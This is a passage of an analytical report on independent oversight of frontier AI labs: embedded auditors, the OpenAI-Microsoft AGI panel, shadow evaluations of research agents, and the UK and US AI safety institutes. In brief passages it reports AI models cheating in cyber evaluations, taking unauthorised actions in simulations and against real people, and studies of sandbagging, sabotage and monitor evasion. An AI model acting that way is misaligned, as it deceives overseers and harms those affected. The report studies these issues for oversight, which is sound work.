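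Speed is another reason to have auditors in place permanently. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports the paper's estimate that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing slows the feedback loop. A year's research would then take about five weeks, and more than three years of progress at the old rate would happen during a four-month assessment. An auditor who arrived only after a warning would spend much of that time learning where the company kept its records.

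Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, co-wrote the proposal and signed it in a personal capacity. Their involvement is notable because their companies would have to admit the auditors. The proposal also warns of a danger in government control, since badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except its favourite.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

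Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. Chan and colleagues also cite bank supervision, along with American nuclear regulation. But a bank does not choose its inspectors, agree on the scope of their work or decide whether to invite them back. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their assessors, and in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

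This gives assessors a reason to stay on good terms with the company. OpenAI has not yet agreed on the scope of METR's second assessment, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio better access and publication rights after its current review. Even an assessor that wants these things so it can do better work may hesitate to publish harsh criticism. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised.

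Financial ties to a company can also compromise an assessor's independence. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot, for instance, own its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial relationships, and that people observe a cooling-off period when moving between a company and an auditor, in either direction. They also want standard terms so that companies can't choose the most agreeable auditor. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down that much money suggests independence, but disclosure is still useful because readers of Goodfire's findings should know about the offer.

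It may not matter much if the money ultimately comes from the companies. The US nuclear regulator recovers most of its budget from fees on the industry it oversees. A developer could similarly pay a fixed levy to a public body, which would then choose the assessor. It matters more that the developer cannot withhold payment or replace the assessor after an unwelcome finding.

The company can also put pressure on the employees an assessor depends on. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face inquiry. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason involved improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. He does not say whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from speaking openly to assessors.

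Outside assessors have gained more freedom to publish their findings, though they started with little. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outsiders' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant". METR wrote its own report on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Anthropic has since given up the same right over METR's work.

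Assessors can publicly criticise a company, as METR did over the way Anthropic had presented its speed-up figure in August. They can also refuse to give an opinion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. But neither changes a company's rating. To change it, an assessor would need a legal right to make the finding, or a company's binding promise to accept it.

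### The argument that some access is better than none

OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that without the November agreements, outsiders would see almost nothing. No law forced the company to sign them, and no standard yet exists for embedded assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors will get deep access to the tools and models most important for checking safety claims. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but insists they fall well short of Altman's promise. METR made a similar case for its June evaluation, calling it "an excellent step forward" because the two sides could work out how to do such evaluations without the friction of formal oversight.

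The results so far support this reply: for measurement, imperfect access is usually worth having. Two researchers with three weeks at OpenAI found security flaws that the company says it has since patched, though the researchers have not verified the fixes. If they had refused to start until OpenAI offered employee-level access, those flaws might still be unpatched.

The reply is weaker when a company uses an assessment as evidence that its own rating is right. A customer who reads that four independent organisations are working inside OpenAI might assume that at least one of them checked the rating published the next day. Assessors can prevent some of this confusion by stating plainly what they did not examine, as Apollo has promised to do in its reports. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors" that would enforce standards and could revoke accreditation, modelled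 on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

Assessors would also need more people who know how to use stronger rights. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, and the Hugging Face investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the records they already had. If assessors have too few qualified people, they may rely on AI systems to check how much work AI is doing.

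## The expert panel for OpenAI's AGI declaration, and the shortage of experts

For six months, OpenAI had a contract that allowed outside experts to overrule it on whether it had reached AGI. There is no sign that the experts ever met. The contract covered AGI rather than research automation, but it is still a useful precedent because any panel on research automation would have to fill the same gaps.

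### From OpenAI's decision to a panel's

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). The companies' 36-page contract used nearly the same definition as the charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

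At first, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI. Microsoft had no say in the decision, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI therefore had a motive to declare AGI early and free itself from Microsoft's claims. By contrast, it has a motive to delay a Critical finding on self-improvement, because that finding would oblige it to stop development.

A 2023 agreement added a financial test, according to a report by The Information that Willison cites. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could check this more easily than the charter's wording, but it is a poor measure of what AI can do. A popular chatbot could earn $100 billion without automating any research, and a company could automate all its research with a model it never sells.

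On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel found. But verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so Microsoft would have lost $2 billion for every $10 billion of OpenAI's revenue if the panel had verified AGI.

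In a joint statement with Microsoft in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) changed terms that had depended on them, announcing that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. The announcement did not mention the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. OpenAI published only a summary of the new terms, which leaves out Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel could in theory still apply to those rights.

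Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September make that unlikely. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. "Welcome to the AGI era" therefore had no contractual effect. Five months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with billions of dollars at stake.

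### What the contract left open

The companies never publicly named a member of the panel. In 2025, The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they also had not disclosed the panel's criteria or what they meant by AGI.

| Question | What the companies made public | What a panel on research automation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | OpenAI, by declaring AGI | The power to open an inquiry itself |
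| Who appoints the members? | OpenAI and Microsoft, but not how they would choose them | Appointment by someone other than the developer |
| Which definition binds them? | That it was unchanged in February 2026, but not its wording | A published wording, fixed in advance |
| What may they see? | Nothing | Internal models, usage logs and staff of the panel's choosing |
| What standard of proof and deadline apply? | Nothing | Both, and a default answer if the deadline passes |
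| Who can challenge the finding? | Nothing | A right of challenge for the developer and for others |
| What follows from it? | Changes to payments, research rights and exclusivity | Precautions set in advance |

The experts could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, and of the panel's rules, this one would do the most damage if a safety panel copied it. They could reject a premature declaration, but they could not step in if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. That made sense in a commercial contract, where Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare too soon. With research automation, the greater danger is that a developer crosses the threshold and doesn't report it, in which case a panel that had to wait for a declaration would never meet.

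OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposing interests in the payments under their contract, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's evidence. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator and those two choose a third, which works because both sides take part. A safety panel would lack this advantage, because when a developer rates its own model for self-improvement, the public has the opposing interest but no representative. If the developer chose the panel, someone else would need the power to reject its choices.

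The definition would have caused trouble for any panel. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and asks whether anyone could measure the milestone before putting the system to work. Research automation thresholds are narrower, which helps, but OpenAI has been just as vague about its next goal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced a plan for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and promised to "define what that means" at that point. A panel would therefore have no definition to hold OpenAI to until the company was ready to claim success.

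In April, the companies tied the payments to a date and a cap, so that nobody had to decide whether AGI had arrived. A safety rule could copy part of this approach. For instance, a law could require stronger precautions from a set date unless a panel found that a developer was still below the threshold. A delayed finding would then leave the developer under the stronger precautions, rather than leave the public without them.

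### How many people could judge

Thousands of academics can tell whether a piece of machine learning research is any good, but far fewer people know how a frontier laboratory works from day to day. Judging whether AI has doubled a laboratory's pace requires that knowledge, and most of the people who have it learned it as employees.

Author lists give a rough idea of how many independent experts there are. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has 48 authors, and the 2026 evaluation of AI research agents discussed below has 24. One person worked on both, which leaves 71 people, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an employer. Their affiliations include law schools and an insurance company, so perhaps a third, about two dozen, have the technical background to judge frontier research. That share is a guess, and many qualified people worked on neither paper. But even five times that number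 would be about the same as the 130 employees whose productivity estimates Anthropic collected in a single survey.

An expert's affiliation also does not show whether they own shares in a developer. Developers pay staff partly in equity, and people who leave may keep it. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, which valued OpenAI at roughly $500 billion. A former employee with 0.001% of the company would have held shares worth about $5 million. No panel's fee could offset an interest of that size, and a public institute could hardly match it to keep its best people. A developer can also try to buy an assessor outright, as OpenAI reportedly tried to do with Goodfire.

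Staff moves between AI companies and assessors have mixed effects. Steven Adler, one of Brundage's co-authors, used to work at OpenAI, and former employees like him bring knowledge that outsiders cannot get any other way. But an assessor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to judge it leniently, and each one who takes such a job shrinks the pool of assessors. If most of the people who move go to the companies, the outsiders who remain will know less and less about current practice.

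### Asking the people who already know the answer

The most careful recent attempt to have experts judge AI agents' research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credits, computing power for experiments and access to the web. An author of each original paper then graded the result like a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

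Both graders rejected what they read, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But after small, weak tests, they dropped the ambitious ones within about ten hours and did not change direction again. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. Both agents used less than half of their credits.

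The graders' judgement is trustworthy because they had spent months on the same question. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper on tables, saw that his agent had tried a few signals, failed, and concluded that no useful signal existed. A reviewer new to the subject might have accepted that conclusion as a finding. The agents also could not have looked up the answers, because nobody had published them. The questions were open-ended, unlike the five tests behind OpenAI's High rating, which all have answers that a computer can check.

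Ordinary peer review is much less reliable. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 25, both accept only 12 or 13, so each rejects about half of the papers the other accepts. A panel voting on a borderline case could be just as inconsistent, and its finding might depend on who was on it. A developer can also exploit this inconsistency by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions give a 65% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

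Experts' general impressions were not reliable either. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators what they expected. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%, which was reasonable. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to meet errors they could not fix and get stuck. The agents fixed all but one of the problems they met. A panel should therefore examine agents' completed work, and not just vote on what its members believe agents can do.

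The method has weaknesses too. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They also co-wrote the evaluation, and a member of the team that ran it had co-written one of the two original papers, so the shortage of experts affected even this study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews so that others can check them, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a partial repeat. The papers were bad enough that bias probably did not decide the result, but it could affect the verdict on a better paper.

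For a certifier, the results are relevant mainly to whether AI can replace researchers. They are evidence that Opus 4.8 could not fully replace a research staff, but an agent that does all the engineering could still greatly speed up a laboratory. The evidence is also dated, because both developers had released several stronger models by the time OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November.

### Why it is hard to repeat

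Two rejections are too few to establish how often agents fail, because an agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. An agent with a true success rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of n rejections in a row. To show with 95% confidence that p is below some ceiling, an assessor needs enough consecutive rejections that an agent at the ceiling would have less than a 5% chance of getting them all. The table assumes that grading each paper takes three days of an author's time, since Kirgis and colleagues write only that it takes days.

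| Success rate to exclude | Rejections needed in a row | API credits at $3,000 each | Authors' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | $15,000 | 15 days |
| 20% or more | 14 | $42,000 | 42 days |
| 10% or more | 29 | $87,000 | 87 days |
| 5% or more | 59 | $177,000 | 177 days |

The credits cost very little compared with what a developer spends on a model, but the experts are harder to find. An assessor would need about 150 gradings a year to rule out a 10% success rate for a company that releases a model every ten weeks. Each grading would have to be done by someone who had just spent months on that question and had not yet published. The assessor could give several companies' models the same question, but someone would still have to read every result. A clear failure carries more information than the table accounts for, because a paper that scores 1 out of 6 is far from passing, but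 this helps only while models are far below the threshold.

Another difficulty is that the questions that matter most for research automation are the ones developers work on internally. The people who have spent months on OpenAI's unpublished problems are its employees. If they grade the agents, the company is again making the decision. If academics grade them instead, the questions may not be the ones that drive progress at a frontier laboratory. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of that progress depends on open-ended research.

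### Remedies and their costs

A panel could require members to sit out decisions about any company in which they hold shares. This is easy to adopt but leaves a conflict of interest, because a finding that forces OpenAI to halt could raise the value of a member's shares in Anthropic. Requiring members to sell all their shares in AI developers would address the conflict more fully. However, shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the requirement would deter the people with the most recent experience, who tend to hold the most shares.

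Cooling-off periods, which Brundage and colleagues want for moves in both directions, have a similar drawback. Suppose a pool of 60 independent experts gains 12 people a year from the companies and loses 12 to them. A two-year rule would bar 24 of the 60 from the panel at any time. With a new release every ten weeks, those who had waited out the two years would also have missed about ten generations of models. Shortening the ban and letting former employees testify to the panel but not vote would preserve more of their knowledge.

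Developers could second engineers to the panel for a few months to examine another company. These engineers would understand what they saw better than almost anyone else. But they would return to a competitor knowing the examined company's secrets, and their employer would gain if the panel made its rival stop work. They might also go easy on a rival whose engineers will examine their own company next year. It is therefore safer to have seconded engineers advise on how to read a training log than to give them a vote.

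Academics with access have fewer conflicts of this kind, and there are enough of them to grade many shadow evaluations. They do not all need to understand frontier laboratories, because each could grade agents on the one question she knows best while a small panel with deeper access weighed the results together with the company's records. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise. However, developers control the access, so a panel that depends on their permission could grade only the models they are willing to show. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and the company had deliberately limited the research abilities of Fable 5, the version it sold.

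AI systems could save the most time, since they can review a paper in minutes. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. But it listed fatal flaws next to trivial ones and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the results cannot show whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected good papers too. A panel could test this by including good papers written by people. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might still share its blind spots.

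An AI grader good enough to relieve the shortage of experts would create another problem. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could use an AI system that reliably judges research to train agents to do better research. The grader could therefore help a developer cross the threshold, and the agents trained with it would have learned to satisfy that grader in particular. The panel would need to deny developers access to its grader and have people regrade a sample of the papers the grader passed.

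## Government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

Governments already employ some of the experts that a panel would need. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models before release, and neither sells AI products. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI, though small, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work. But there is no public record of either institute declaring that a company had crossed one of the company's own thresholds, for AI research or anything else, and neither can make such a finding legally binding.

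### What the institutes may do

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its mission, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". When the government launched the report in December 2025, it said the report was not meant to make policy recommendations (DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). AISI therefore has a mandate to measure AI risks, but not to determine or declare that a threshold has been crossed.

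CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major US frontier developer now takes part, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and it can test them in classified settings with experts from other agencies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

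Both institutes depend on the developer's consent. The developer chooses whether to hand over a model, which version, and how long before release.

| Question | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Can it enforce a finding? | No, it has no regulatory powers | No, and neither companies nor other agencies have to listen to it |
| When does it see a model? | Often before release, by agreement | Often before release, by agreement |
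| What does it publish? | Regular evaluations, including unflattering ones of American models | Model assessments until June 2026, then a joint one of a Chinese model in July |
| What does it spend a year? | About eight times as much as CAISI | $10 million |
| Who leads it? | A chief executive, Henry de Zoete | An acting director, who also heads its parent institute |

The budget comparison comes from the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In July, Transformer reported that AISI's budget was almost six times CAISI's and its staff more than three times as large. The difference shows in the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

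CAISI has been largely silent since June because administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It continued testing models internally. In July, CAISI (2026) published one assessment, written with AISI, which found that the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed those of the leading closed American models. AISI's involvement is a reason to trust the result, but if CAISI can publish only on foreign models, it cannot certify American ones.

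### Zero Energy

AISI's work on hacking shows how much a government institute can contribute on a question that suits it. In December 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI reported that the model had completed the institute's hardest simulated attack in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 attempts, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it.

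AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent five months building the simulation, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers planted no route to the goal, whereas AISI's earlier simulations contained a chain of weaknesses that a model could find and follow. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a model had to produce the correct password hash (a scrambled form of a password that an attacker can reuse) for an administrator's account on the research network. AISI told the models the goal but gave no hints. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

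GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is strong evidence about this particular task. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row (0.78¹²), so Astra's true rate under the same conditions is very probably higher than 78%.

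However, the test conditions favoured the models. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models started from "a position of assumed compromise". An attacker outside a real company would first have to break in, and a model that managed this a quarter of the time would complete at most a quarter of its attacks. The network also had automated defences but no security team watching it. AISI switched off the safeguards included in customers' versions and ran the tests without internet access. The next version of the test will measure separately what models can do from outside a network and from inside.

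AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical for cybersecurity. The results do not prove it, because OpenAI's Critical level concerns unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, and AISI tested one simulated network that nobody was defending. However, AISI regards the results as a minimum, because the models behaved in ways that suggest they can do more.

OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical three months before AISI reported on Zero Energy, so AISI independently checked a rating already in force. OpenAI could have kept that rating even if AISI had found the opposite. If OpenAI had rated the models too low, AISI could only have published its results and relied on others to act on them.

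A public measurement by a trusted institute can change policy without a formal determination, at least when the public already understands the danger. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that AISI's findings reached the Prime Minister before a statement that it was time to draw a clear line to keep people in control of AI. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

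### Why research automation is harder to test

Neither institute has announced a comparable test of AI research automation. The posts on AISI's blog since February 2024 are mostly about hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and the control of AI agents. AISI's closest work on the subject was in 2024, when it funded Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work and how to test for it. AISI has also tested models on software engineering, and by late 2025 the best ones completed hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier. These results are relevant, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds require much more than an hour of competent programming. If CAISI has tested research automation, it has not published the results.

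AISI has done more work on the dangers related to automated research. In late 2025, it compared ten methods of detecting models that underperform on purpose. In April 2026, it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and in July on how well developers' internal monitors withstand attack. A certifier would need all of this work to decide how far to trust a company's evidence, but none of it measures how much research AI is doing.

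One reason for the gap is that research acceleration, unlike Zero Energy, has no correct answer to check against. In Zero Energy, AISI can check whether a password hash is right. It can also reset the network and test an older model, which is how it knows that GPT-5.6 Sol fails where Astra succeeds. Nobody can rerun OpenAI's research from May to October without AI agents for comparison.

To test whether a model can break into a network, an institute needs the model, a network and some computing power. To find out whether the same model has doubled a company's pace of research, it needs the logs, computing records and interviews that an embedded assessor would need, which the company could withhold even if it handed over every model it owns.

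OpenAI's acceleration test covers several months of progress, so an institute that sees a model for only a few weeks before release cannot apply it.

AISI found that giving agents more computing power during a test changes how capable they look and "how fast the frontier appears to move". Two honest assessors could therefore report different accelerations for the same company because one let its agents run for longer. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators can often see when an agent has solved a hacking task by a route they had not allowed, but it would be harder to spot an agent that made an experiment look successful by choosing a convenient baseline.

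Government testers could still do part of the job. They could run shadow evaluations like those of Kirgis and colleagues to test whether a model can replace a researcher. They could also examine disputes over whether progress has sped up. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent figures showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. An institute with both sets of data, including results for unreleased models, could work out why they differ, though it would still have to find out what caused any acceleration.

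### The White House review of GPT-6 Astra

The US government reviewed GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026, but very little about the review is public. Sam Altman confirmed the review on 2 September, calling it a "productive process" and saying that although it was voluntary, "we of course did it." Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), which reported his remarks, attributes the review to the Trump administration but doesn't name the office that ran it.

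Executive Order 14409 of 2 June set the framework for such reviews. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order told the Treasury to work with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on a classified method of measuring models' cyber skills. It also told them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release. The order forbids a mandatory licence or approval (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

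In cybersecurity, then, the US government has its own threshold and named agencies to apply it. The method is classified, so outsiders cannot see it work, which limits its value as a precedent for research automation. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Axios reports that the administration does not plan to release it. Even a developer that wanted to follow the rules might not know them until it joined the process.

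The administration published no finding on Astra. OpenAI started releasing the model the day after Altman's remarks and presented the limits on Astra's cyber capabilities as the company's own safeguards. The review may or may not have influenced those limits. The order concerns cyber skills, so there is no reason to think that anyone in government asked how much Astra sped up OpenAI's research.

Calling these reviews "voluntary" may also be misleading. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the government's first such request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", The Journal reported. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with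 a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. A company that has seen a competitor face such restrictions has good reason to accept an invitation to be reviewed.

CAISI had little to do with the June decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a "war of influence" among people close to the president. The government had technical evidence from its own experts and apparently gave it little weight. Any certifier would need some assurance that its evidence will influence decisions.

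### Proposals to enlarge CAISI

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current funding. That would roughly match AISI's budget, if the Associated Press' comparison is right. The institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI. It considers money less important than autonomy, and wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. The institute also wants CAISI to place its own employees inside frontier companies, where they could see major research projects and how unreleased models are used.

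Its most relevant proposal is for CAISI to write guidelines for managing rapid improvement in AI. These would set thresholds for unacceptable risk when AI does AI research, state how much human oversight such research needs, and specify what should happen when a model reaches a given level. Crossing a threshold would prompt the government and companies to consider moving people and computing power from automated research to safety work, wider use of existing AI, and defences against new dangers. This response is milder than the halt in OpenAI's Critical level, so the government could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

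The institute does not think that research automation justifies such a response yet, and it does not ask companies to commit to particular guidelines. It does not clearly propose that CAISI should rule on whether a particular company has crossed a threshold, but it comes close by saying that $84 million would probably be too little for tasks that include recognising when conditions justify a response.

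A weakness of the proposal is that it relies on companies to volunteer much of the evidence. The institute lists what policymakers should know, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, how often people review each kind of task, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. No law requires companies to disclose most of this information, and the institute recommends only that they share it voluntarily. It would make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and incidents. CAISI could therefore end up applying thresholds to figures that companies had chosen to release. Its staff inside the companies could fill some of the gaps if the companies admitted them and gave them unrestricted access.

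The research organisation RAND has identified the same gap. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting, from frontier laboratories to hardware vendors, on the share of research that AI has automated, the computing power used for AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement came from AI-generated ideas. OpenAI has since published more figures about its agents, but it chose what to count and can stop publishing them at any time. The contribution of AI-generated ideas matters most for showing that AI caused an acceleration. It is also probably the hardest to report, because researchers who develop an idea in conversation with an agent may not be able to tell afterwards whose idea it was.

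Reporting should come before any attempt to make CAISI a certifier, because CAISI, however large its budget, would have to guess whether a threshold had been crossed if the threshold depended on numbers nobody collects. Companies could begin recording these numbers now, and an auditor or a court could use the records even if Congress never enlarged CAISI.

### Whether a government institute should decide

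An institute loses no revenue when it reports that a model is dangerous, and it does not depend on pleasing the developer for its next contract. AISI used this freedom in September when it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had little to gain from admitting this failure, so the admission makes its other reports easier to believe.

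Government institutes also have the advantage of security clearances. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI agents doing research have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems. To judge that risk, a certifier may need intelligence about foreign attackers that private assessors usually cannot see. Government testers also answer to ministers and legislatures, at least in principle, while METR and Apollo Research answer to their own boards.

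Yet both institutes share the private assessors' main weakness, which is that they see only what developers agree to show. This is especially awkward for AISI because most of the models it tests belong to American companies. Britain has no AI company of comparable size to protect, which helps AISI's independence, but it would find it hard to force OpenAI to open its internal records in San Francisco. The US government could do that much more easily if Congress passed a law.

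American politics has meanwhile damaged CAISI, the body that would use such a law. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. Many people would now suspect revenge if CAISI ruled that Anthropic had crossed a threshold, or favouritism if it cleared OpenAI. Sound evidence would not do much to remove these suspicions, especially if CAISI could not publish it.

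In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to bring it prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right. An adviser benefits from being close to the president, but a certifier has to be able to announce things the president does not want to hear. The Institute for Progress' direct line to the White House would suit an adviser better than a certifier.

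CAISI may also favor American companies. Its agreements with developers are partly meant to inform the government about international competition in AI, and its duties include serving as the industry's main point of contact. A finding that obliged OpenAI to stop developing a model would slow an American company while its Chinese rivals continued. Officials could avoid that outcome without falsifying a test by asking for another month of evidence, which in this field may be long enough for the finding to be out of date.

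OpenAI's support for CAISI also deserves some caution. The company has lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power and asked for more money for it. It may sincerely want competent testers, and it may also prefer a small civilian office that publishes its work to security agencies that could delay a release in secret. Both motives are compatible with a better CAISI, but Congress should not let AI companies design the body that tests them.

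At present, AISI could credibly measure what models can do, and perhaps judge whether they could replace researchers. Neither institute could certify that AI research has accelerated. For CAISI to do so, Congress would have to give it a right to companies' records, a director whom the White House could not dismiss at will, and a duty to publish its conclusions even when some of the evidence had to stay secret.

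## The European Commission and its scientific panel

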